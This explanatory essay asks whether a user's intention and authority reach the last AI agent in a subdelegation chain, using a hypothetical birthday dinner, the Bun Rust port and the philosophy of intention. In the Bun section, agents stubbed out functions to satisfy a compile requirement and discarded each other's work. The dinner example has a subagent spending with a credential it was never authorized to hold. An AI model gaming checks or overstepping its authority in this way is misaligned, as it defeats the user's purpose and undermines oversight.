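# Subdelegation among AI agents: whether a user's intention and authority reach the last agent in the chain

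## From user to orchestrator to subagent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. Besides writing text, it can take actions such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or spending money. An agent subdelegates when it passes on all or part of a task delegated to it. The principal is the person on whose behalf all the agents act. The orchestrator is the agent that takes the principal's request and divides it among other agents. A subagent is any agent that gets its task from another AI agent, and it may divide that task again.

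People now routinely use systems of this kind. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates the change to the rise in early 2026 of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Within weeks of its release, hundreds of thousands of people were connecting it to their email, calendars and files, and users now give such agents jobs like planning a trip. The coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor also use a main agent with subagents (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *MS-Eval*). In all of these systems, the user talks to the first agent, but the agent that makes a payment, sends a message or deletes a file may be several steps down the chain.

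### What happens at a handover

A single agent works in a loop. The model chooses the next step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it judges the task complete. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call with a structured request. A payment tool, for instance, takes an amount, a payee and a card, and moves the money. Requests and results accumulate in the context window, the text the model can process at once. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training.

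An orchestrator hands out work through a tool call. It writes a brief, the text that the next agent will work from, and the system starts a new agent with that brief in a nearly empty context window. Each such step is a handover. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, documentation for developers who build on Claude models, the brief is the only content that the parent agent passes down. The subagent also starts with standing instructions for its role, a list of its tools and, usually, a file of general notes on the project. It doesn't get the parent's conversation with the user, its collected results or its standing instructions.

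The subagent then runs its own loop. It may also write briefs for subagents of its own, and each brief can change the wording of the instructions. Anthropic's default allows three layers of subagents below the main agent and twenty running at once. When a subagent finishes, only its last message returns to the parent, which may shorten it before the user reads it.

Subagents get a thin brief by default, but there are exceptions. A "fork" is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, and some subagents can send messages to others by name. An orchestrator can also paste the user's exact words into every brief.

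Anthropic gives each subagent its own tools and permissions separately from the brief, so the settings may allow more or less than the brief asks for.

### Why the brief is short

The main reason to use subagents is to save space in the orchestrator's context window. An agent that reads dozens of files to find one function fills its window with material it won't need again. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, because the side search happens elsewhere and only the result comes back. Zhu and colleagues point out that models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long text, so crowding does harm well before the window is full. Separate windows also let agents work at the same time, so a job takes only as long as its slowest part. They also let a designer give each agent a role with its own instructions and tools. *Intelligent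 AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that if a task needs little background, an orchestrator can give it to a less trusted agent without exposing much private information.

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, tested whether passing on selected background works better than passing on everything. They used 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions take web searches and several steps of reasoning, and varied only the background that came with the instruction. The system got 86% right with no background, 84% with the orchestrator's full history, and 96% with background the orchestrator selected. Those averages don't match the paper's own breakdown by difficulty, which works out at 42, 42 and 46 right answers out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Selection scores highest either way, but it leads by only four or five questions, so the result is only suggestive.

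Whether to delegate at all is less clear. Ding and colleagues ran eight models on 166 workplace tasks, with and without subagents. Using subagents raised the cost for nearly every model. It helped most of the open-source models solve more tasks, but the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, solved fewer. In more than half of the cases where a lone agent succeeded and the team failed, the cause was a subagent's failure that carried through to the final result.

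When an orchestrator selects what to include in a brief, it has to judge what information the next agent will need before that agent has met the situation where it might need it. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar hazard when an agent condenses its own history. If the summary drops a condition the user stated early on, no error appears, and every later step proceeds without that condition. A brief is also a summary, and researchers have measured such losses in chains of language models.

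### A dinner in Lisbon

Ana asks her assistant to book a surprise dinner in Lisbon for her mother's eightieth birthday. The dinner is for 20 people and can cost at most €3,000. The venue must have step-free access because her mother uses a wheelchair, and nobody must contact her mother. The assistant, as orchestrator, briefs a venue agent, which briefs a messaging agent, which calls a payment tool.

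Suppose the assistant writes this to the venue agent:

> Find and book a restaurant in Lisbon for a birthday dinner for 20. Total budget €3,000. Step-free access required.

That is a competent brief, with everything that bears on choosing a restaurant. The venue agent finds one and writes to the messaging agent:

> Confirm the table for 20, pay the €600 deposit and send the details to the family.

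The messaging agent looks up the family in Ana's contacts and writes to all of them, including her mother. No agent disobeyed its brief. The prohibition was left out at the first handover because it looked irrelevant to finding a restaurant, but the messaging agent, one handover later, needed it.

Ana's request involves four things that may or may not reach the last agent in the chain. Its content is what she asks for, including any conditions and prohibitions. Its purpose is her reason for asking, here to surprise a particular woman with a happy evening. Authority is the right to act for Ana by booking in her name and spending her money, as distinct from the technical ability to do so. Answerability is the duty to explain the outcome and bear its consequences. A problem with just one of the four can spoil the dinner.

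Start with content. The messaging agent's brief explains the occasion, Ana has approved the booking and the deposit, and the company behind her assistant stands by what it does. But somewhere on the way 20 people have become 12, and eight relatives have no seat. Knowing the purpose doesn't help, since nothing about an eightieth birthday implies 20 guests. (It might have helped with a missing line about step-free access, if the brief had mentioned the wheelchair.)

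A brief can state every condition correctly and still leave out the purpose. Ana asked for step-free access because her mother uses a wheelchair, but only the words "step-free access" reach the venue agent. It picks a restaurant with a level entrance whose only toilets are at the bottom of a staircase. The booking meets every condition Ana set, she approved the payment, and the company accepts that its agent made the choice, but her mother still can't comfortably spend an evening there.

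A loss of authority is harder to notice because it needn't change the outcome. Suppose Ana let her assistant spend on her card but never agreed that it could pass that permission to agents run by other companies. The messaging agent still receives a credential (a digital token that lets its holder perform specified operations) and uses it to pay the deposit. The restaurant is the right one, the brief gave the reason for the dinner, and Ana's provider will answer for the result. But nobody with the power to do so had authorized the messaging agent to use the token. Agency law has a rule on when one agent may appoint another.

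In another case, the agents pass everything down the chain correctly, but the restaurant closes permanently a week before the party. Ana wants her €600 back and an explanation of why the deposit was non-refundable. Her assistant has only a one-line summary, "booked and confirmed". The messaging company points to the brief its agent received, and the venue company points to its terms of service. Each agent did what Ana wanted, for her reasons and with her permission, but nobody has to answer to her.

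### Fifty workflows and one engineer

A much larger chain ran in May 2026, when Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, the widely used program for running JavaScript that he created. They translated all of its code, some 535,000 lines, from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 workflows in Claude Code over 11 days, each a scripted loop that gave tasks to many agents. Sumner was the only engineer watching them. He discloses an interest in the story, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and he used one of its models before release. Willison (2026) checked Sumner's claim that Claude Code now uses the Rust port. His own copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, which supports that claim but not Sumner's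 account of how the port was made.

Sumner began by discussing the translation with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned that conversation into a written guide for the later agents. One agent translated a file, two reviewed the result, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers received the changed code without the translator's reasoning, and were told to find what was wrong with the code. The limited brief was a safeguard here. Sumner thought that whoever writes code wants it accepted, so someone else should judge it.

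At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. By Bun's count, the port took 6,778 commits (saved batches of changes) and around $165,000 of model use at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

Some of what went wrong looks much like Ana's dinner. Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a working directory began issuing commands that shelve or discard unsaved work, including each other's, and Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid this. Later he asked for all the crates, the units that make up Rust code, to compile. The agents "stubbed out" functions that wouldn't compile, replacing them with empty ones that would. They followed the wording of the request but missed its purpose, which was a working program. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers, and a few hours later the stubbing stopped.

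Another loss was found only after the merge. The port contained a temporary value, with a comment deferring the proper one to a later phase, which never supplied it. The number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. Bun lists 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed.

This is a favourable case for a chain of agents. Sumner, whose purpose the agents were serving, watched for most of the 11 days and could correct the instructions within hours. The agents were also copying existing software, and a test suite with over a million checks, independent of the programming language, could catch many departures from it. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the code himself, so he was clearly accountable for the result. Ana has no test suite for a dinner, and she has gone to work instead of watching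 her agents. Her chain also ends in a message and a payment, and Tomašev and colleagues class emails to outsiders and financial trades as irreversible acts that call for stricter limits than tasks such as drafting an email.

### Two answers

On one view, all four things reach the last agent as long as no link in the chain breaks. Ana's request is the reason for the first brief, the first brief is the reason for the second, and the payment happens because of both. People have always worked this way. A cook may never meet the customer whose order he fills, but the meal is still clearly for that customer. Someone who holds this view can point to Bun, where dozens of agents produced the program Sumner wanted, though few of them could see any of his own words.

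Tomašev and colleagues take the opposite view, that authority, responsibility, accountability and intent are gradually lost as the chain gets longer. They argue that delegation should transfer the first three and make the intent clear, as well as split up the task. They worry that today's agents comply with any request that doesn't trigger a hard safety rule. In a chain from A to B to C, each agent then acts as an "unthinking router" and passes on small mismatches with what the user meant. The researchers base this on an analogy with research on human organisations and don't measure it. Still, the message to Ana's mother is the sort of failure they have in mind.

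Much of the disagreement is about what it takes for something to reach the last agent. Perhaps it is enough that an agent higher up had the purpose and chose well in light of it. In that case, it is no more troubling that the payment tool has no information about the birthday than that a cash register has none. But if the agent that acts must have the purpose itself when it would make a difference, the chain failed Ana even though every agent in it followed its brief. Both views also treat content, purpose, authority and answerability as a unit that either reaches the last agent or doesn't, but the dinner gives some reason to expect that some of them can reach it without the others.

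## What it means to pass on an intention

Ana intends the dinner to happen before she writes to her assistant. Whether that intention can reach the messaging agent depends on what an intention is. AI researchers have mostly taken their answer from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes his planning theory as foundational for the field.

### Intentions as parts of plans

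On one common view, an intention is a combination of desire and belief. Ana's intention would be her desire for a dinner plus her belief that she can bring one about. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) thinks this leaves out planning. People decide in advance what they will do, and these plans coordinate their later actions in a way that desires don't.

Bratman gives the example of wanting to play basketball and to finish a paper on the same day, knowing he can't do both. He can have both desires without being irrational. But intending both would be a mistake, because his intentions have to fit together into one plan that he could carry out if his beliefs are true. Bratman calls this requirement strong consistency.

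Intentions are also stable. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes this stability as a rational resistance to reconsideration. People don't have the time or attention to keep reopening every decision, so they often leave settled ones alone out of habit.

The plans are also partial, as Bratman stresses in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. The planner has to fill in the means before the plan can work. Ana has settled on a dinner in Lisbon for 20 people but still has to choose a restaurant. Her plan already rules out some, such as a place up a flight of stairs.

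The word "intention" can refer to Ana's attitude of being committed to the dinner or to the content of that attitude, which is what she is committed to. Bratman notes the same ambiguity in "plan", which may mean someone's state of having a plan or an abstract structure that describes the states of different people. If Ana's brother also becomes committed to this dinner, there are two attitudes with the same content, and he can lose interest while she stays committed. The content of her intention includes more than the content of her request, because it also covers her reason for the dinner and conditions she never thought to mention.

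### Four readings

"Ana's intention reached the messaging agent" could mean any of these:

| Reading | What it requires of the later agent |
|---|---|
| Transfer | It comes to have Ana's own state of mind. |
| Adoption | It forms a new intention with the same content as hers. |
| Instruction | It acts on an instruction that stems from her intention. |
| Incorporation | Its act is a step in her plan, whether or not it has any information about the plan. |

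Passing on an intention does not transfer the user's state of mind to the agent. If Ana decides an hour later that she would rather have lunch, the messaging agent keeps confirming a dinner until somebody sends it a correction. If it had her state of mind, it would now be aiming at lunch too.

Adoption works better near the top of the chain. The assistant has Ana's full request in its context window and can take all of it as its aim (leaving aside whether a program can have aims of its own or has them only in the sense that ink on paper has meaning). Each later agent can adopt only what its brief mentions, and by the time the task reaches the messaging agent, the content no longer includes the surprise.

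Splitting the plan this way also removes a check, because the demand for consistency applies only to the intentions of a single agent. Ana couldn't rationally intend both to send the details to her whole family and to keep her mother from finding out, since she knows her mother is family. But only the venue agent plans to message relatives, and it lacks the prohibition given to the assistant. Each agent's plans are therefore consistent, and no agent is in a position to notice the conflict between them.

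The messaging agent passes the instruction test. Its brief exists because of the venue agent's brief, which exists because of Ana's request. The message to her mother passes too, so we can use the test to trace where an instruction came from, but not to check whether it still matches what Ana wanted.

Incorporation requires the least of the later agent. Ana can count on the 7:10 tram to bring half the guests, and its driver can do his part without knowing about the birthday. The payment tool is in much the same position. The difficulty is that Ana never thought of the deposit. It was a step in the venue agent's plan, and it is part of hers only if her plan includes steps that agents further down the chain add.

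### Delegation as a place in someone's plan

Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, base their theory of delegation on incorporation. An agent A delegates to B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan. A delegates a task, which they define as a pair consisting of an action and the state of the world it should produce. Someone who asks only for a result therefore also delegates at least one action, even if she doesn't know which one.

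In weak delegation, A has the task as a goal, believes that B can and will do it in time, and prefers to get it done through B. A then relies on B and aims not to do the task herself. B needn't know about any of this, so the tram driver counts as a delegate. *Delegation as a communicative act* gives a rival account in which delegation is a kind of speech act directed at the delegate. This would exclude the driver, because Ana has said nothing to him.

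Strict delegation rests on an explicit agreement. A and B hold mutual beliefs, including that A wants the task done through B, that B can do it, and that B has committed to A and intends to do it for A. Slides for a talk titled *Delegation and mental states* also list a mild form between the weak and the strict.

In *Delegation and mental states* (2007), Lorini, Troquard and colleagues distinguish passive from active delegation by whether A has to do anything to get B to act. A passive delegator thinks B may well act anyway, and waits. An active delegator believes that B won't act unless she intervenes, and doesn't believe that the result will come about whatever B does. In their definition, someone intends that something be so if she has it as a goal, doesn't believe it has been achieved, and believes it won't happen unless she intervenes. It follows in their logic that an active delegator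 intends that B see to the task, whereas a passive one doesn't. So Ana intends that her assistant see to the booking, but she has no intention about the tram.

All of these definitions require A to have beliefs about B. Ana has never heard of the messaging agent, so it is hard to say that she delegates anything to it, even weakly. She delegates only to her assistant. Ferreira makes the related point that the immediate delegator of a subtask may not be the principal.

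Even strict delegation at every link wouldn't have kept the party a surprise. The definition requires mutual beliefs about the task, but it doesn't require B to know the wider goal that the task serves. The venue agent and the messaging agent could agree completely about the table, the deposit and the message without discussing the surprise. The conditions also don't include a right to assign the task. IGI Global's handbook entry *What is Goal-Delegation* calls this notion of delegation broader and more basic than the institutional one that organisations use.

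### The argument that intent cannot be delegated

Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, claim that one agent can delegate an obligation to another but never an intent. They are designing systems in which people and AI agents fill formally specified roles, and they want a clear record of who owes what. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. An intent consists of a goal, a plan for reaching it and a readiness to commit to the plan.
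2. All three are internal to a particular agent.
3. No agent can inherit another's internal state. It can only form one of its own.
4. An obligation is external and observable. One agent can transfer it to another by a speech act, and a record can show who holds it.
5. So delegation can pass on an obligation but not an intent.

In one example, software matches patients to clinical trials and a physician decides whether to enrol them. When the staff changes, the duty to decide passes to another physician. The first physician's intent to keep the patient safe doesn't pass with it, and the second has to form her own.

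The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is true of mental states in general. If Ana tells her brother that the restaurant closes at eleven, he forms his own belief rather than receiving hers, but we still say that she passed the information on. The premise therefore rules out transfer but not adoption. Milosevic and Rabhi allow that a receiving agent "may form their own intent", and two physicians can plainly both intend the safe enrolment of the same patient. Their symbolic version of the claim obscures this, because it denies that one agent's intent is equivalent to another's even though the goal, plan and readiness might match in every detail. The argument doesn't rule out instruction or incorporation either, since neither requires the later agent to have any particular internal state.

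The third premise holds even for software, which can be copied. A forked subagent and its parent are two agents whose content matches at first but can differ a moment later. If Ana messages the parent to cancel the dinner, the fork carries on arranging it.

Milosevic and Rabhi also defend non-transferability by arguing that it preserves each agent's autonomy. This seems a weaker argument. Autonomy may be a reason to want agents that reason for themselves, but it doesn't show that they can't adopt someone else's aim, and Ana would presumably be happy with an assistant that adopted hers.

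The other half of their claim is too strong as written. Their formal statement allows any agent to pass any obligation to any other, but their own case study forbids AI agents from making the final enrolment decision, so the physician can pass that duty to a colleague but not to the matching software.

### Filling in what the user left open

Ana's request is what Falcone and Castelfranchi call an open delegation, one that doesn't specify the task completely. In a closed delegation, the other agent only executes elementary actions. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that people often have to delegate openly. Ana doesn't know which restaurants have room for 20 that evening, so somebody who can check must find out. She therefore also delegates the search for a plan and some of the choices within it. If the agents then divide the work, they can end up with a plan that nobody knows in full, although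 each part is known to at least one agent.

The venue agent adds a particular restaurant, a €600 deposit and a message to the family. Ana would also have had to add details if she had organised the dinner herself, but she would have chosen each one with the rest of the plan in mind. When agents delegate, the means one agent chose becomes the next agent's whole task. The venue agent can treat the restaurant as one of several ways to give Ana her dinner, but the messaging agent just has a table to confirm. If the restaurant replies that its only table for 20 is up three steps, nothing in the messaging agent's brief gives it a reason to hesitate. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, adds plasticity to stability as a norm for good planning. An agent will struggle to adjust the right parts of a plan if its brief doesn't distinguish Ana's ends from another agent's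 choice of means.

An argument of Bratman's about one person's actions helps explain how something Ana never considered could count as carrying out her intention. A player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. He hits the first target through skill, and so he hits it intentionally. If he had intended to hit it, he would also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying just as hard for that one. It would have been irrational to intend both, because he knew he couldn't hit both, yet his strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that an intentional act needs some intention behind it, but not necessarily an intention to do that very thing. Extending this from one person to a chain of agents takes a further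 step. Still, if an intention can cover an act that its owner didn't specifically intend, a booking at a restaurant Ana has never heard of could count as carrying out hers.

Suppose the assistant sends two venue agents to two restaurants, each with a brief to book a table for 20. A single agent could sensibly try both restaurants and keep one booking, because it can watch both attempts. Two agents with separate briefs may make two bookings and incur two deposits, since, unlike in the example, no linked machine shuts down to prevent this.

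Bratman suggests that a plan, taken as an abstract structure, may be "some sort of partial function from circumstances to actions", which is a rule that assigns an action to some circumstances and nothing to the rest. If *f* is Ana's plan, it assigns "leave out my mother" to the circumstance "telling the family about the dinner" and nothing to "the restaurant wants a deposit". An addition fills in the plan if it extends *f* by adding an entry where there was none. A short brief restricts *f* by keeping only some of its entries. An agent that extends the restricted plan may therefore add an entry that contradicts one the brief left out, as the venue agent did with the message to the family.

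An addition should at least agree with *f* wherever *f* has an entry. The deposit passes this test and the message fails it. The restaurant with the downstairs toilets also passes, but it isn't strongly consistent with Ana's plan, because the plan includes a comfortable evening for her mother, and Ana knows her mother can't manage stairs. The venue agent doesn't know this, so there is no conflict relative to its own information. But consistency should be judged against Ana's beliefs, because the plan is hers.

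Consistency still isn't enough to pass on an intention. Suppose the venue agent also books a boat trip because the boat company pays a commission. The trip fits the budget and doesn't conflict with anything, but the agent didn't choose it as a means to the dinner, and Ana would be right to say it had nothing to do with what she asked for.

Whether an agent has carried out Ana's intention doesn't depend on whether she approves of the result. She might hate the wallpaper in a restaurant that is otherwise just what she asked for, and the booking would still carry out her intention, if not very well. She might also approve of a result that doesn't carry it out, as some distinctions that Falcone and Castelfranchi draw between kinds of help show. An agent that books the restaurant and also arranges a taxi that takes wheelchairs gives over-help, doing more than Ana asked within her plan. One that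 finds every restaurant full and books a hotel's private dining room instead gives critical help, reaching the result by a different plan. Both seem to be carrying out her intention. In hyper-critical help, the agent acts on interests that the client hadn't taken into account, and neither performs the delegated action nor fully achieves the delegated result. It might decide that Ana really needs time alone with her mother, and book the two of them a weekend by the sea. Ana may be delighted, but the agent has replaced her plan instead of carrying out her intention.

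An agent in the middle of a chain can't apply these tests reliably, because they refer to Ana's whole plan and her beliefs, and the agent has only its brief. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request breaks no safety rule but is ambiguous enough to question, and to challenge the delegator or ask a human. That would help with gaps an agent can detect, such as a missing date. But the venue agent's brief asked for "a birthday dinner for 20", and the agent couldn't tell from this that one member of the family mustn't hear about it.

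## Can a machine with only derived meaning relay an intention?

However Ana's intention reaches the messaging agent, its content has to pass through programs. Some philosophers think that no program means anything by the words it produces. If they are right, Ana's chain may have a defect that careful brief-writing could not fix.

### Thoughts, words and thirsty lawns

The dispute is about intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define as aboutness, a property that a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. The term is easy to confuse with "intention", so the philosopher John Searle capitalised it in his 1983 book on the subject, as Jafarov (2019) notes in *Intentionality and Perception*. Ana's intention to give a dinner is an intentional state, but so are her belief that her brother is free that evening and her fear that her mother will find out.

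Words and signposts are about things, but they seem to get their meaning from people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sound is a word only if a speaker or a community gives it a meaning. Searle calls this derived intentionality. He calls the kind that thoughts have intrinsic, and John Haugeland calls it original. A thirsty person, for example, is in a state directed at drinking, while the French sentence "j'ai soif" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. Searle calls a third kind "as-if" intentionality, as when we call a lawn "thirsty" although it isn't in a state about anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* summarises Searle's 1992 book as holding that the meaning of words rests on the biologically more basic intentionality of the brain.

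Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, brains, and programs* that running a program is never enough to produce original intentionality. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the characters by shape. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back answers that a native speaker might have written. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

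Some critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. He also argues that connecting the program to a camera and motors wouldn't help, because the pictures would reach the man in the room as more symbols. The same presumably applies to an agent that can make phone calls and payments. Searle thinks any intentionality that computers appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and ...".

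*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) restates the distinction between original and derived intentionality in a discussion of language models. If a system has only derived intentionality, any meaning in its states comes from outside it. The paper takes no position on what original intentionality consists of, whereas Searle ties it to the causal powers of brains.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about Ana's chain could use this distinction as follows:

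1. To relay an intention, a go-between must grasp its content.
2. Grasping a content takes original intentionality.
3. Language models have at most derived intentionality.
4. So a chain of language models relays nothing. At most it causes effects.

Searle would accept the claims about grasping and about models, but he doesn't make this argument himself. He says people naturally talk of an automatic door as knowing when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". The door understands nothing, but it still serves the purpose its owner installed it for. Someone who agrees with him about computers could likewise regard the agents as a complicated tool that Ana uses to book a dinner. To conclude that the agents relay nothing, the sceptic also has to claim that a go-between must grasp what it passes on.

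The conclusion does point to a real difference between causing an effect and relaying an intention. Ana's request causes a data centre to use slightly more electricity, but nobody would say that it relays her intention about dinner to the electricity meter. Still, a machine might be able to relay an intention without understanding it.

### Messengers who don't understand

Suppose Ana wants to tell a cousin in Porto that the dinner is a surprise. She could send a sealed letter, which the postman carries without reading, or a telegram, which the operator could tap out letter by letter without knowing the language. She could also send a messenger who speaks no Portuguese but has memorised the sounds. In all three cases the cousin learns that the dinner is a surprise, although nobody in between understood the message. Similarly, if the rules in Searle's Chinese room told the man inside to copy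 a Chinese note and push it under the next door, the note would still mean what its author meant.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, go further and describe a case with no messenger. A page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. Shakespeare's name on the copy still refers to him. They call the meaning of the biographer's original text basic, and by their definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. The copy's meaning is derivative and depends on a suitable causal connection to the original.

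The photocopy example is hard for the sceptic to reject. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) defends the claim in its title, but accepts that a photocopy has meaning if the original means something and the copying process preserves that meaning. Neither condition requires the copier to understand anything.

The sceptic could retreat to saying that a photocopier doesn't relay anything, because only agents relay things. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) draws a similar distinction between whether a model's words refer to something and whether the model itself does. But the retreat makes the sceptic's conclusion much weaker. It would show only that Ana is the one doing the relaying, and her intention could still get through.

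We still need a way to tell relaying from mere causing. As a rough test of whether a process carries a feature of its input into its output, Lederman and Mahowald suggest changing the feature in the input and seeing whether the output changes to match. They don't claim that the test is strictly necessary or sufficient. If the restaurant would have received a request for 12 places had Ana asked for 12, that is some evidence that the chain carries the number. The electricity meter fails the test because it would show about the same reading either way. A chain that always ended in a request for 20 would also fail, even though Ana wouldn't notice anything wrong this time.

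### Memory and names

Even a single person's reasoning depends on content that is preserved while the person isn't attending to it. *Content Preservation* (Burge 1993) opens with Descartes's remark that in a long deduction we can know the last link connects to the first without seeing all the links between them at once, because we remember having gone through them. On Burge's account, memory in such cases preserves an earlier result with its content and justification, rather than supplying a new premise about what we once thought. He gives testimony a comparable role between people, so Ana's brother can rely on a cousin's word that dinner is at eight without checking where she heard it.

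This suggests that the chain can preserve something even if the last agent doesn't survey all of it. But Burge is writing about thinkers who understand what they remember and what others tell them, so the comparison with software covers only part of his account. His critics also object that human memory rebuilds the past instead of storing it. AI agents can do both. The context window stores Ana's exact words, which fits Burge's account, but an orchestrator that writes a new brief rebuilds her request and can change it.

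In Saul Kripke's account of names, someone gives a thing a name, others pick it up from them, and the name passes along a chain of speakers. A speaker far down the chain can use the word "zebra" to talk about zebras because of where the word came from, even if she knows next to nothing about them. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) uses this account to explain how AI systems might talk about the world.

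Kripke adds the condition that each person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to their pet aardvark, they haven't met this condition, and their "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark.

Suppose Ana wants her uncle João to sit beside her mother, and her contacts also include a plumber called João. A human assistant who messages the plumber by mistake still meant the uncle, because she intended to use the name as Ana did. That intention makes the message a mistake. If a program has no such intention, it is less clear whether it has misapplied the name or has started using "João" to mean the plumber. Ana can still judge the result wrong by her own intention, but the program would not have failed to meet any standard of its own.

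Copying a name doesn't raise this problem. A photocopier has no intentions, yet the name on the copied page still refers to Shakespeare. Kripke's condition applies when someone uses a name afresh, so it matters for an agent that writes its own sentences and much less for one that passes on Ana's sentences.

### Where original meaning comes from

The sceptic's other two claims assume that original intentionality exists and that people have it while models don't. Daniel Dennett denies that anything has it. He imagines a man who goes into hibernation to reach the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect his capsule until then. The robot has to form plans that its designer never foresaw, but a follower of Searle would say that its states have meaning only because of the designer's purposes. Dennett points out that natural selection built us in much the same way, as machines for preserving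 genes, so if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

If Dennett is right, Ana's brother also has only derived intentionality, so by the sceptical argument he couldn't relay a message either. But people do relay messages, so anyone who agrees with Dennett should give up the claim that grasping requires original intentionality.

*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) answers Dennett on Searle's behalf. The paper identifies four claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. It argues that Dennett establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. There is also a reason to resist the comparison with the robot. A signpost gets its meaning from people who already mean something by it, and the robot's designer has purposes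 to pass on to the robot. Natural selection has no thoughts or purposes, so it may explain how original intentionality arose without being a source from which ours is derived.

I think this reply is right about the word "derived", but Searle still has to explain why, if a process without thoughts produced original intentionality once, training a language model couldn't do it again. He would say that brains have causal powers that a program lacks. He compares intentionality with lactation, and nobody expects to get milk by running a computer simulation of a cow. But a computer really does perform arithmetic, and asking whether meaning is more like milk or more like arithmetic is close to asking the original question again.

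Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains Ruth Millikan's view that a word can have meaning without a mental state behind it. A convention survives because it serves some function, as a statement serves to give the hearer a belief. It has intentionality if it serves that function by mapping onto the world. Millikan's best-known example is the honeybee's dance, whose angle and length correspond to the nectar's location. That correspondence lets other bees find the nectar, and no bee has to intend anything by the dance.

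A brief consists mostly of instructions. On Millikan's approach, the function of "Confirm the table for 20" would be to get its reader to confirm a table for 20, because people have long used such sentences successfully in that way. Grindrod thinks that models' words can qualify for this kind of meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that, even if he is right, it doesn't follow that models have any mental properties, because the theory doesn't address whether they use the mapping intentionally. This is a good objection to using Millikan to show that models grasp content. But if a brief can have meaning even when no mind produced it, the agents in the chain may not need to grasp anything.

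*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. It equates intentionality with having a finite structure, in silicon or living tissue, that generates correct and independent outputs over some domain, and it counts current language models as having one. The paper presents this as a rival framework rather than a refutation of Searle. It would certainly not persuade him, since the man in the room also produces correct answers. The definition also relies on competent judges to say which outputs are correct, and a follower of Searle will ask where the judges got their understanding.

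### Whether a model's words refer

A narrower dispute bears more directly on the text of a brief. Mandelkern and Linzen compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand, and it means nothing. In the other, a student called Luke texts it after reading a single, false sentence about Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this. He still refers to Peano, although his only substantial belief about him is wrong, because the name he uses has a history in a community that uses it for Peano.

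A language model trained on the same sentence would get "Peano" with the same history. So the fact that the model has never met Peano or tasted an apple isn't a decisive objection. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models' words refer. They think this depends on whether models belong to the relevant speech community, and perhaps on whether models can have a very thin intention to use words as that community does. They think children have such an intention long before they can describe it, but leave open whether models do.

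Hattiangadi and Schoubye say no. They agree that the intention can be implicit, but a speaker still needs concepts that explain why she uses a word as she does. Someone who knows both meanings of "bat" has two concepts, and whether she means the animal or the cricket bat depends on which concept leads her to speak. A model breaks text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. They point out that "bat" gets the same vector in either sense. The model then learns to predict tokens, and it never consults a belief about animals or cricket.

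Some of this is less damaging than it looks. The vector for "bat" starts out the same in every sentence, but the model adjusts each vector in light of the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in sentences about caves and cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still make their more general point that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations. As for the tokens, Lederman and Mahowald observe that a photocopier doesn't detect words either. It responds to ink, and all that matters is that the words that come out are the same as those that went in.

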